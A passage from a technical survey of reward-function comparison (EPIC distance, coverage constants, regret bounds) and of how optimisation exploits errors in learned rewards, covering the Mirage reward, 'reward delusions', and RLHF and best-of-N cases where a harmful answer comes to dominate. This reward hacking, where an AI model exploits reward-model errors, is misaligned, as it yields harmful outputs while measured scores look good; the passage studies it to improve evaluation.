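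Averaging over time first also works here. The sum then becomes W_α(d_π, D) / (1 − γ), where π is whichever policy has the larger distance, and this is never greater than the original sum. If D is an equal mixture of the two occupancy measures, setting α = 2 makes this term zero, so the Lipschitz assumption is no longer needed.

The theorem as stated has a mistake. It defines L as the Lipschitz constant of R₁ and R₂, but the proof applies the lemma to the standardized rewards, which are canonicalised and then divided by their size. Multiplying both rewards by a small number shrinks the regret and ‖R₁‖₂ by the same factor and leaves the EPIC distance unchanged, so the part in brackets should not change either. But if L is the constant of the original rewards, it shrinks too, and the part in brackets changes.

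A counterexample has one state, an action a between 0 and 1, and a uniform D. The true reward is 1 − a. The learned reward is the same, except that it rises to 2 over the last ten-thousandth of the range. The optimal action is 0 under the true reward and 1 under the learned reward, so the regret is 1 / (1 − γ), while the EPIC distance is 0.02. Dividing both rewards by a million reduces the Lipschitz constant L to 0.02, and with α = 1 the stated bound is then only 28% of the actual regret.

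The theorem is correct if L is the Lipschitz constant of the standardized rewards. Canonicalisation at most doubles a reward's Lipschitz constant, so L is at most twice the original constant divided by the size of the smaller canonical reward. L is large for rewards that are flat almost everywhere and steep in a few places. Some common rewards have no finite L. For example, the sparse reward in PointMass, one of Gleave and colleagues' test tasks, jumps from 0 to 1 when the agent comes within 0.05 of the origin, so Theorem A.16 does not cover it.

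Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024) use the theorem to justify a training method in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*. They have demonstrations from two experts with different priorities, such as speed and energy efficiency, and want policies that compromise between them. Their method learns a new reward while a penalty holds its EPIC distances to the two earlier rewards near chosen targets. They derive a regret bound from Theorem A.16, with α at least 2, and conclude that training can optimise this bound directly. This is only partly right, because the penalty controls the EPIC distances in the bound but not the relaxed Wasserstein distance between D and the new policy's transitions.

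### Does the regret vanish with the distance?

In a finite MDP with a fixed K, the regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does. This doesn't follow from Theorem A.16 in continuous spaces, because for any fixed α the Wasserstein term stays the same however close the rewards are. Gleave and colleagues prove the continuous case separately in Theorem A.18. They assume that the rewards are Lipschitz, that finitely many balls of any given radius can cover the space of transitions, and that the density of D is at least some δ > 0 at every triple (s, a, s′).

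The proof covers the space with small balls of radius r. If the gap between the standardized rewards reached 3Lr anywhere, it would be at least Lr throughout some ball. D gives every ball at least some minimum probability, so the average gap under D would be at least Lr times that minimum. If the average gap is below this level, the gap must be below 3Lr everywhere, including wherever the optimal policies go.

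The theorem also assumes that the policies' own distributions have densities, which would exclude the agent that stays at 0.5. But the proof uses this assumption only to ignore balls with zero volume. In an ordinary space such as a line segment or a cube, no ball has zero volume, so the result holds for that agent too.

L has to be the standardized constant here as well, and the same one for all the rewards in the sequence. Otherwise, one could make the spike in the counterexample ever narrower and scale the learned reward down to keep its slope below 1. The EPIC distance would go to zero while the regret stayed at 1 / (1 − γ). (Optimal policies in this example have no density, but giving each peak a small flat top would fix that.)

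Requiring positive density at every triple is a strong condition because it applies even to triples that the environment's dynamics rule out. A D drawn from rollouts in a deterministic environment does not meet it, because each state and action leads to only one next state.

Theorem A.18 also gives no rate at which regret falls as the EPIC distance shrinks, and in high dimensions the fall can be extremely slow. Under a uniform D, a tent-shaped gap of height h and fixed slope has a root-mean-square size proportional to h^((n+2)/2), where n is the number of dimensions of a transition. Guaranteeing a gap ten times smaller at the point where the agent settles therefore requires an EPIC distance about 30 times smaller in one dimension. If the state has four numbers and the action has one, transitions have nine dimensions and the distance must be about 300,000 times smaller.

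## What goes wrong when the reference distribution misses an optimal policy's transitions?

All of these bounds require D to cover, or nearly cover, the transitions that both optimal policies take. When D misses some of them, it is easy to construct a bad reward that looks good. We can take the true reward and pick a transition that the agent can repeat but D never draws, then raise the reward for that transition until the optimal policy takes it. The two rewards still agree on every transition that D draws, so only canonicalisation can reveal the difference.

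In the toy MDP, let D be uniform over the six possible transitions that end in A or B, and let the learned reward add λ for staying in C. Under this reward, an agent that goes to C and stays there earns 0 at the first step and λ at each later step, for a return of 9λ. Always going to A still returns 20, so the agent prefers C when λ is above about 2.2. With λ = 3, the regret under the true reward is 20, the maximum possible.

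### How the change leaks into the distance

Canonicalisation spreads the added reward to other transitions, within the limit given earlier. That limit is Proposition 4.3 of Gleave and colleagues, and its proof gives the exact change for each transition. Canonicalisation is linear, so one can canonicalise the added reward separately. If the addition is λ on the transition (x, u, x′), the correction for any transition (s, a, s′) is

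λ · D_A(u) · D_S(x′) · (γ[s′ = x] − [s = x] − γD_S(x)),

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The correction is largest when the agent leaves x for a different state, and its size there is the limit in the proposition.

In the example, x is C, and with uniform D_S and D_A the correction lowers the canonical reward by 0.144λ on the two transitions in D that start in C and by 0.033λ on the other four. The part of the reduction that all six share does not affect the correlation, so the correction's only effect is to lower the transitions from C by λ/9 relative to the others. With λ = 3, the EPIC distance is 0.15. If D were uniform over all nine possible transitions, the distance would be 0.58.

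EPIC registers the change, but the signal gets weaker as the environment grows. With uniform D_S and D_A, the factor D_A(u)D_S(x′) is 1/9 in the toy MDP, 1/45 in a 3 × 3 gridworld with five actions, and 1/10,000 with a thousand states and ten actions. But the λ needed to attract the agent doesn't have to grow if the raised transition is only a few steps away. Broad D_S and D_A keep an error on one transition from spreading, but they also make the error harder to notice when the agent will seek out that transition.

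The signal disappears completely if D contains no transitions into or out of x, because the correction is then the same for every transition in D. For example, if D contains only the four transitions that start and end in A or B, the distance is 0 for any λ, even though D_S gives C a probability of one third.

Changing the reward on impossible triples can also cancel the signal, because the correction depends only on the average reward for leaving x, and that average includes those triples. In the toy MDP, choosing "go to A" in C never leaves the agent in C, but canonicalisation gives this triple the same weight as staying in C by choosing "go to C". Lowering its reward by λ restores the average, so the distance under the original D is exactly 0 while the regret is still 20. A learned reward is unlikely to cancel the signal exactly by accident, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward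 Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards can be unreliable on impossible transitions.

### The Mirage reward in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues built a reward of this kind to test whether their distance would be misleadingly small for it. They used PointMaze, a physics simulation in which a point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. They drew D from rollouts of three policies: a random policy, an expert trained on the true reward, and a mixture that switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each time step. D_S and D_A changed along with D.

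The Mirage reward is higher near a "mirage" state than the true reward is at the goal, and equals the true reward everywhere else. The mirage state is far from the agent's starting point, on the opposite side of the wall. Random rollouts rarely reach it, and expert rollouts are even less likely to, because it is not near the best path to the goal.

The experiment also included four learned rewards. "Regression" fits a network to the true reward's values, and "Preferences" fits one to comparisons between short clips. The other two come from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from expert demonstrations. One AIRL reward depends only on the state, and the other also depends on the action. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, and the average true return of nine policies trained on that reward.

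| Reward | Random rollouts | Expert rollouts | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

When distances are estimated from expert rollouts, Mirage is no farther from the true reward than the true reward is from itself. With random rollouts, Mirage's distance is 17.0, about half that of the best learned reward. Yet the policies trained on Mirage perform almost as badly as the worst in the table.

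The result for expert rollouts is more worrying because they cover the best policy for the true reward about as well as any data could, but still miss the policy that Mirage produces. Someone who uses good demonstrations as the reference distribution would have the same problem.

With random rollouts, the wide confidence interval for Mirage's distance is a sign that something is wrong. The 95% interval runs from 3.5 to 35, while the intervals for the learned rewards are all within 1% of the mean. Mirage's estimate presumably depends on the few samples that happen to land near the mirage. Expert rollouts show no such sign, because Mirage's interval is 0.02 to 0.09, close to the interval of 0.02 to 0.07 for the true reward compared with itself.

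The mixture exposes Mirage because it switches policies within a rollout. The expert's actions often take the agent around the wall, and the random actions then carry it away from the goal. Pooling separate random and expert rollouts would not have the same effect, since the pooled data could give the mirage no more probability than whichever source gives it more. Even the mixture is imprecise, because it rates Mirage about the same as the state-only AIRL reward (397 and 404, with overlapping intervals), although the policies trained on Mirage do somewhat worse.

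The two other distances that Gleave and colleagues tested are also misleadingly low for Mirage under expert rollouts. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) compares the total rewards of whole episodes, and it puts Mirage below 0.01 on the same scale. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) measures how far one reward is from the closest rescaled and reshaped copy of the other. It puts Mirage at 6.3, compared with 38.9 for Regression. Under the mixture, Mirage's ERC distance rises to 166 and its NPEC distance to 597.

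The choice among these three distributions matters much less for the learned rewards than for Mirage. Each learned reward's EPIC distance varies by a factor of less than 2, compared with about 8,000 for Mirage, and the order of the four rewards never changes. The test was also easier for Regression and Preferences because Gleave and colleagues had trained them on samples from the coverage distribution, the same kind of data used in the test.

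### Four deliberately bad reference distributions

A second set of tests used distributions that nobody would recommend:

- σ draws the state, action and next state independently, each from its marginal distribution in random rollouts.
- Ind draws every component of both states from a standard normal distribution, and the actions uniformly between −1 and 1.
- Jail consists of random rollouts confined to a square 0.09 wide, with the goal 0.5 away.
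- π_bad consists of rollouts from a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.

The EPIC distances from the true reward, again multiplied by 1,000, were as follows.

| Reward | σ | Ind | Jail | π_bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preferences | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
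| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

In Gleave and colleagues' results, EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changes under two of the four distributions, although they write that it changes under only one. Under σ and Ind, the rewards keep their usual order, from Regression to the AIRL reward with actions. Under Jail, Preferences comes first and Regression drops to third. Under π_bad, the two AIRL rewards swap places, and the confidence intervals are far too narrow for this to be noise. The paper contrasts EPIC's one change with two for NPEC, but NPEC's ranking also changes under Jail and π_bad, so EPIC does no better on this measure. ERC needs complete episodes, so it works only with Jail and π_bad, and its ranking changes under both.

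Jail shows that a badly chosen D can make some scores too high and others too low. Policies trained on Regression perform nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, but Regression scores 705, almost the same as a reward that is completely uncorrelated with the true one (707). This is probably because the true reward barely varies inside such a small square, so small errors in the fit dominate the comparison. Mirage's score of 0.03 is too low.

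Under six of the seven distributions, all but the mixture, Mirage wrongly ranks closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. The failure under Ind is a little surprising, because a normal distribution gives some density to every state, including those near the mirage. That density is evidently far too low near the mirage.

### Learned rewards that only work for one policy

Mirage is an artificial reward, but the AIRL results suggest that training can produce something like it. AIRL trains a reward to distinguish a policy's behaviour from an expert's, while training the policy, called the generator, to maximise that reward. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the two generators had true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. But when they trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7,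 even though they had picked the best of five AIRL runs.

They explain that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator makes but fail on the different transitions a new policy makes as it learns. Judging each reward by its generator therefore means testing it on a distribution that misses the new policy's transitions.

EPIC flagged both AIRL rewards under all three main distributions, including the expert rollouts, so D doesn't always need to cover the new policy to expose a bad reward. The AIRL rewards must have been wrong on many transitions in D as well, while Mirage is exactly right except near one state.

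McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the same pattern in rewards learned from preferences. They use "sampler" for the policy trained alongside the reward and "relearner" for a new policy trained on the frozen reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, with the number of comparisons fixed. When the sampler trained longer, it performed better, but the relearner performed worse.

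One hypothesis is that a well-trained sampler produces almost nothing but good behaviour, so the reward model learns very little from its clips about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A relearner needs that information because it starts with random behaviour. In one run, the clips were concentrated at high true rewards after 8 million steps of sampler training, but were spread much more evenly after 1 million. The effect did not appear in a small gridworld, where training the sampler beyond 400,000 steps increased the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, but the relearners still did well.

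A second gridworld shows more directly how a mirage can arise by accident. A narrow doorway connects an inside room to an outside room, and the agent gets its reward for staying inside. The samplers mostly stay inside, so they collect little data from the outside room, and a neural network can give squares there almost any reward. Some of these rewards were higher than any inside. McKinney and colleagues call them "reward delusions". With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

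Averaging five reward networks lowered these false peaks, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so their returns didn't reveal the problem. A reward distance could miss it too if D came from the sampler's rollouts, because D would then have the same gap as the training data.

These experiments are small and use simple true rewards and simulated preferences. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same mechanism causes the relearning failures seen in more complex tasks, or whether averaging several networks would help there.

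### When the dynamics change

D can also miss an optimal policy's transitions because the environment changes after the comparison. Skalse and colleagues describe three states in a cycle, where both available actions always move the agent to the next state. Two rewards are 0 on every transition that can happen, but on the impossible transitions, one gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. While the cycle keeps its direction, every policy gets the same return, so the difference doesn't matter. If the cycle runs backwards at deployment, every transition is one that used to be impossible, and an agent trained on one reward chooses the wrong action under the other at every step. With γ = 0.9, the regret is 10, the largest possible.

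The gridworld with the Path and Cliff rewards has a similar gap. Gleave and colleagues computed the distance of 0.27 between the two rewards using a D that was uniform over the 45 state-action pairs, and they computed each next state as if every move succeeded. In the slippery version, an agent that chooses "right" can slide down instead, but D gives that transition zero probability. K is therefore infinite in the slippery version, which is the case the example is supposed to warn about.

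The bound still holds here because both rewards and their canonical versions depend only on the squares before and after the move, not on the action. One can therefore apply the coverage condition to the total probability of all triples with the same two squares. As long as a slip only takes the agent to a square it could have reached with another action, the pair of squares has a probability of at least 1/45 under D, so K is at most 45.

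The same argument helps in the toy MDP if "go to A" sometimes lands the agent in C, provided both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches. It doesn't help when a reward depends on the action, for example by penalizing effort. A learned reward that takes the action as an input may also respond to combinations of action and outcome that weren't in its training data.

For example, suppose the learned reward in the toy MDP is correct except that it gives 20 for choosing "go to B" and arriving in C, which cannot happen during training. With D uniform over the nine possible transitions and uniform D_S and D_A, the distance between the learned and true rewards is 0, because the error raises the average reward for leaving every state by the same amount. Now suppose "go to B" lands the agent in C one time in ten at deployment. The learned reward for choosing "go to B" then averages 2.9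 per step, compared with 2 for "go to A", so the agent chooses "go to B" forever and gets a true return of 9 instead of 20. With D uniform over all 27 triples, the distance would have been 0.81.

A change in dynamics doesn't always do this much damage. Gleave and colleagues also trained policies in a second version of PointMaze, with the wall moved so that policies from the first version run into it. The distances computed in the original maze still separated the good rewards from the bad ones. Policies trained in the new maze on Regression and Preferences got returns of −6.30 and −5.04, while those trained on the two AIRL rewards got −22.7 and −29.0.

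Small differences between these returns are weak evidence about the reward functions. Policies trained on the true reward returned only −6.59 in the new maze, clearly worse than those trained on Preferences. No policy can beat the optimal one under the true reward, so part of this gap must come from the training algorithm.

### Does training a policy avoid the problem?

Gleave and colleagues respond to the Mirage result by noting that every black-box test of a reward, including training a policy on it, has predictive power only on the transitions visited during testing. This is true, but training a policy visits different transitions from those used to compute a distance. Training exposed the error in Mirage because the algorithm optimizes for high reward, which led it to the mirage state. Rollouts from a fixed policy don't tend to move toward states where the learned reward is too high.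 Training an agent on the learned reward is therefore a more direct test of whether an agent will exploit errors in a known environment than computing a distance from a guessed D.

This advantage largely disappears in a new environment. For example, the swapped reward passes the rollout test until A closes. A reward distance can include transitions that the trained policy never makes, even ones that are currently impossible, but only if whoever chooses D thinks of them. It can also help explain a bad rollout. The AIRL rewards had high distances, so the rewards were probably at fault, and not just the training of the new policies.

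McKinney and colleagues conclude that more studies of learned rewards should train new policies from scratch. Adam Gleave, who led the work on EPIC, is a coauthor. The conclusion is consistent with his earlier work, in which he and his colleagues recommended reporting EPIC distance in addition to policy-based measures.

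## Is it enough that every transition has some probability?

If the reference distribution D gives every transition some probability, then K is finite and a small enough error guarantees low regret. But how small the error must be depends on D. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that some level of error is low enough for each such D, but that no single level is low enough for all of them.

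### Safe and unsafe distributions

Their reward functions depend only on the state and the action, so D is a distribution over state-action pairs. The error of a learned reward R̂ is its average absolute difference from the true reward R, divided by the range of R:

error = E_D |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / range(R).

The range is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward. Fluri and colleagues also rescale regret, dividing the lost return by the gap between the best and worst possible returns. Regret is then 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. In the toy MDP, where returns run from 0 to 20, an agent that stays in B has a regret of 0.5.

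Given an error level ε and a regret level L, D is safe if every policy that is optimal for a learned reward function with error at most ε has regret below L. D is therefore unsafe if even one such reward function has an optimal policy with regret of at least L.

Unlike EPIC, this error counts harmless changes such as rescaling. A low error is therefore a stricter requirement than necessary, yet a learned reward that meets it can still fail badly.

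### Why both results hold

The positive result says that if D gives every state-action pair some probability, then for any L above 0 there is an ε that makes D safe. The proof is short. Let D_min be the smallest probability that D gives to any pair. If the error is at most ε, the differences |R̂ − R| summed over all pairs come to at most ε · range(R) / D_min. No policy's occupancy measure exceeds 1 on any pair, so the lost return is at most this sum divided by 1 − γ. The regret is therefore below L whenever

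ε < (1 − γ) · D_min · L · range(J) / range(R),

where range(J) is the gap between the best and worst returns. The threshold that Fluri and colleagues give is also proportional to D_min. In the toy MDP the condition simplifies to ε < D_min · L. With D uniform over the nine pairs, an error below 1/18, or about 5.6%, keeps the regret below 0.5.

The negative result is that D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the pairs it uses have a total probability below ε under D. The bad reward equals the true reward except on the pairs this policy uses, where it equals the highest true value. The policy earns the maximum at every step, so it is optimal under the bad reward. No pair changes by more than range(R), so the error is at most the total probability of the changed pairs, which is below ε.

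In the toy MDP, "always go to C" uses two pairs: going to C from B, and staying in C. Suppose D gives each of them probability 0.01 and each of the other seven pairs 0.14. Setting the learned reward to 2 on the two rare pairs produces an error of 0.02. "Always go to C" then ties with "always go to A" under the learned reward, and raising the two values slightly would break the tie in its favor. The true return of "always go to C" is 0, so its regret is 1. With this D, the positive result guarantees regret below 0.5 only if the error is below 0.005.

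The two results are compatible because D is fixed before ε in the positive result, so ε can be made small enough for that D, whereas ε is fixed first in the negative result, so D can give a bad policy's pairs a probability below ε. Because of the negative result, a developer who measures an error of 2% can't tell whether it is low enough unless they also know how rarely D contains bad behaviour.

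Such distributions are easy to obtain because bad behaviour is less probable in data collected by a better agent, as with the expert rollouts in PointMaze.

Canonicalisation offers some protection here because it spreads the change to common transitions. With uniform D_S and D_A, the EPIC distance between the true reward and the bad one is 0.42, although the error is only 0.02.

In some environments no D is safe. Suppose more than 1/ε policies have a regret of at least L, and no two of them share a state-action pair. The probabilities under D of their sets of state-action pairs sum to at most 1, so at least one set has a probability below ε. For a chatbot, this happens at ε = 0.01 if every prompt has more than 100 different unacceptable answers, even if D is spread evenly over the answers.

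### Checking a known environment

Fluri and colleagues give an exact test for whether a distribution D is safe when the environment and the true reward are known. For each MDP and each L, there is a matrix M with no negative entries such that D is safe if and only if every entry of M · D is greater than ε · range(R). The matrix doesn't depend on ε or D.

A case with one state and three actions, worth 1, 0.6 and 0, shows where the rows come from. Let L be 0.5. Choosing the middle action has a regret of 0.4, so only the worst action is bad enough to matter. Write D₁, D₂ and D₃ for the probabilities of the three actions, from best to worst. A learned reward can make the worst action look best in three basic ways:

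- raise the worst action by 1, for an error of D₃;
- lower the best action by 1 and the middle one by 0.6, for an error of D₁ + 0.6D₂;
- raise the worst action by 0.6 and lower the best by 0.4, for an error of 0.6D₃ + 0.4D₁.

The error changes linearly between these options, so no mixture of them has a smaller error than the option with the smallest error. D is safe exactly when all three numbers exceed ε. The coefficients of these numbers are the rows of M.

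This exact test can pass a distribution that fails the coverage condition. If D never draws the best action and splits its probability equally between the other two, K is infinite. But the three numbers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, so D is safe for any ε below 0.3. The learned reward may be far too low for the best action, but the agent will then choose the middle one, which is still acceptable. With L = 0.3, the middle action is no longer acceptable, and the same D is unsafe for every ε.

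Computing M requires the true reward, the transition probabilities and a list of all deterministic policies with a regret of at least L. A 3 × 3 gridworld with five actions has 5⁹, or about two million, deterministic policies, and each policy on that list can add many rows to M. The test is also somewhat circular, since anyone who knows the true reward could optimise it directly. It is therefore more useful for studying small benchmarks than for approving a learned reward.

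### Penalising departures from a reference policy

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually subtract from the learned reward a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is the model before this training. The penalty is usually λ times the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the new policy π gives.

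Fluri and colleagues prove that if D has full support, the penalty is smallest at π_ref, and the penalised optimum for the true reward is not π_ref itself, then a low enough error in the learned reward guarantees that its penalised optimum has lower regret than π_ref. Because π_ref has the smallest penalty, the penalised optimum for the true reward can only score higher than π_ref on the penalised objective by having a higher true return. When the error is small enough, the optimum for the learned reward keeps some of this advantage. The guarantee is weak if π_ref is a poor policy, since it only ensures an improvement on π_ref.

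Their negative result also holds with the penalty. D is unsafe if it gives a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C) to the pairs that some deterministic policy with the worst possible return uses. The constant C depends on the MDP, L and the penalty, and accounts for how far the learned reward must rise to outweigh the penalty.

Even with a KL penalty, a learned reward with a very small average error can produce a harmful policy. Suppose a prompt has one harmful answer, worth 0, and every other answer is worth 1. π_ref gives the harmful answer one time in a million, and λ is 1. The penalised optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(R̂/λ). If the learned reward is 17 for the harmful answer and correct for the rest, the new policy gives the harmful answer about 90% of the time, although the average error under π_ref is only 0.000017. Making the harmful answer rarer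 under π_ref doesn't help, because the learned reward needed to make the new policy favour it grows only logarithmically with its rarity, while its weight in the average error falls in proportion to its probability.

A score of 17 is far outside the true range, and *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) calls it unrealistic to expect a neural network to output an unbounded reward. The paper assumes that the learned reward is bounded, which allows a performance guarantee for RLHF without coverage of every response. In the example, capping the learned reward at 1 leaves the probability of the harmful answer at one in a million. The cap does not help an agent trained without a penalty, because the bad reward in the toy MDP needs to exceed the true maximum only slightly to break a tie.

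### Errors on trajectories and preferences

Developers usually fit reward models for language to comparisons, so they don't measure the error on single state-action pairs. Fluri and colleagues show that their negative results carry over to errors measured on whole trajectories and on preferences, because a reward with a small error per step also has a small error by these measures.

A trajectory's returns under the two rewards can't differ by more than the discounted sum of the differences at each step. If D is the occupancy measure of the policy that produced the trajectories, an average difference of 0.04 per step in the toy MDP adds up to at most 0.4, compared with a range of 20. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another equal the difference between their returns. Small errors in the returns therefore produce nearly the same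 predicted preferences, so the bad reward passes this test too.

Counting how often the learned reward picks the wrong member of a pair is no safer. Suppose the learned reward ranks the other responses correctly but puts one terrible response above them all, and π_ref produces that response once in a thousand draws. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include it, so the learned reward's pairwise accuracy is at least 99.8%. But best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest learned reward, returns the terrible response 63% of the time when N = 1,000.

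In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee low regret in expected reward. They argue that the win rate against a reference model is often a better goal, because people supply comparisons rather than numerical rewards. By that measure, best-of-N is optimal if the pairwise error is small and N is well chosen, but it can still exploit the errors when N is large.

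*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a positive correlation between reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark and the chat performance of a Llama model using best-of-32, but models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different performance. The choice of test responses also matters. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models had more trouble with factual errors that language models made naturally than with errors that a model was instructed to make.

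### How often do such errors occur?

A single reward function can make D unsafe, even if no training run would produce it. This standard is reasonable for a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often trained reward models have such errors. It also assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for the learned reward, and real training may stop well short of that.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of a response in proportion to how likely the response already is, so a mistaken reward on a very unlikely response has little effect at first. They prove that the policies trained on the true and learned rewards stay close up to any chosen time, provided the wrongly scored responses start with a low enough total probability.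 (Some errors even help, such as scoring a mediocre response too low when the policy would otherwise get stuck on it.)

The permitted probability is tiny, though. If the features representing the responses have length at most 1, each extra unit of training time divides it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The theorem also covers only a simple class of policies with a single prompt and exact gradients. It is good evidence that a short training run can miss a rare error, but much weaker evidence that a long one can.

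Best-of-N is easier to analyse because N measures the amount of search. It can make a response at most N times as likely as π_ref does, so N limits the coverage constant. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any small error and any sufficiently large N, there is a case in which the regret is roughly √N times the root-mean-square error, even though π_ref covers good responses well. The case can depend on N and the error, as in the negative result of Fluri and colleagues.

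Their experimental results are more encouraging. With 8,192 responses per prompt from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, best-of-N improved accuracy in ten of twelve combinations of a task and a reward model. Both failures involved OASST, the smallest of the four reward models. With OASST, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% on a set of school maths problems and by a similar amount on exam questions, where the drop was barely larger than the margin of error.

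In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for these failures more widely, across 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models on public data. Failures among the highest-scoring responses were rare, and all occurred in code generation. In a separate test on maths problems, they drew 256 answers to each question and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given the question, none showed a clear decline in accuracy as N grew. When they were given only the answer, one model's accuracy on the harder problem set peaked at N = 4 and had fallen six percentage points by N = 256.

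These results suggest that the worst case is uncommon, but only among errors that the samples could reveal. Gui and colleagues prove that an error in only the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N is around 1/δ. The public data contain 32 responses per prompt, so they provide almost no evidence about an error in the top 0.1%. A decline could still begin at any N larger than the number tested.

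### Which errors are harmless?

One way to go beyond worst-case analysis is to make assumptions about the errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as true utility plus an error, and show that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, meaning that large values become rare at least exponentially fast, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high learned reward by occasionally producing a response with an enormous error, with almost no KL penalty and no more true utility than π_ref.

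*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern in controlled tests. Under a KL penalty, a heavy-tailed learned reward and the evaluation reward rose together at first, and then the evaluation reward fell.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed on most samples, although the results for one of them on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that that model would score too highly. The strongest example they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is encouraging, but both models are small by current standards, and a better search might have found a stronger example.

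The independence assumption is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues say it probably fails in practice. Gui and colleagues show that a larger N never hurts when normally distributed errors are independent of the true reward. But when the errors vary most for the worst responses, best-of-N can do worse than picking a response at random, because the highest scores then come mostly from bad responses with lucky errors. In one simulated case where this kind of error made performance fall, the learned reward still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Reward models plausibly have errors of this kind, since responses can be bad in many ways that are missing from the training data.

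## How should the reference distribution be chosen?

The guarantees so far hold for any reference distribution D, but anyone comparing two rewards has to choose a specific D. If they know which policies matter, a formula gives the best choice.

### The distribution with the smallest K

Take a set of policies and the distribution over transitions that each one induces. For each transition x, let m(x) be the largest probability that any of these distributions gives it. The coverage condition requires K · D(x) ≥ m(x) for every x. Adding this up over all transitions gives K ≥ Σm, because D sums to 1. The choice

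D(x) = m(x) / Σm

makes the ratio m(x)/D(x) equal to Σm at every transition that any of the policies makes. So no D has a K below Σm, and this one reaches it.

The argument works for both versions of K. The set contains each policy's distribution at every time step in the original condition, and one occupancy measure per policy in the weaker version. The values of K below are for the weaker version unless stated otherwise.

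In the toy MDP with A closed, the best policy for the user stays in B, with an occupancy of 1 on that transition. The best policy for the swapped reward goes to C, with an occupancy of 0.1 on moving there and 0.9 on staying. The maxima add up to 2, so the best D has K = 2. This D is an equal mixture of the two occupancy measures, because the policies share no transitions. For any two policies, Σm is 1 plus the total variation distance between their distributions, so it lies between 1 and 2. An equal mixture has a K of at most 2, so the formula can improve on it by at most a factor of 2.

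The formula is more useful for larger sets of policies, which can include policies from several environments. Suppose the toy agent may be deployed with A open or closed. The set of optimal policies then also includes one that goes to A and stays there, and the maxima add up to 3. A uniform D over the nine possible transitions has K = 9. The true and swapped rewards are at distance 0.5 under both distributions, so the formula's distribution gives a bound three times tighter than the uniform one.

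K must be at least 5.7 to cover every policy the agent could follow with A open. Under the original condition, the smallest K is 9, because for each of the nine transitions, some policy is certain to make it at some step. A uniform D achieves this value. If nothing is known about the dynamics, every triple (s, a, s′) is certain to occur under some policy in some environment, so the smallest K is |S|²|A|. This equals the upper bound that Gleave and colleagues give for a uniform D, so no other choice of D can improve on it.

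Xie, Foster and colleagues prove the same identity for state-action pairs in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022), with a separate data distribution for each time step. They call the smallest achievable constant "coverability". For each time step, they add up, over all pairs, the highest probability with which any policy reaches that pair. Coverability is the largest of these sums. It is low when different policies mostly reach the same pairs.

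Their main theorem shows that low coverability makes an environment easier to learn in by trial and error, even if the learner doesn't know the best distribution. If the learner's value functions are rich enough, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to coverability and does not otherwise depend on the number of states.

Coverability provably does not rise when the agent's observations include things it can't influence, such as traffic passing in the background. The proof uses a distribution that draws the background at its natural frequency, independently of the rest of the state. When states are images, this is a reason to prefer recorded or simulated observations for D over invented ones, because real backgrounds appear at roughly their natural frequencies.

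The best D is still hard to find. For a single policy, the smallest constant is always 1, because the policy's own distribution covers it perfectly. Xie and colleagues point out that this holds in every environment, so it can't help a learner find the policy. Reward comparison has the same problem, because building a D with K ≤ 2 requires knowing both optimal policies.

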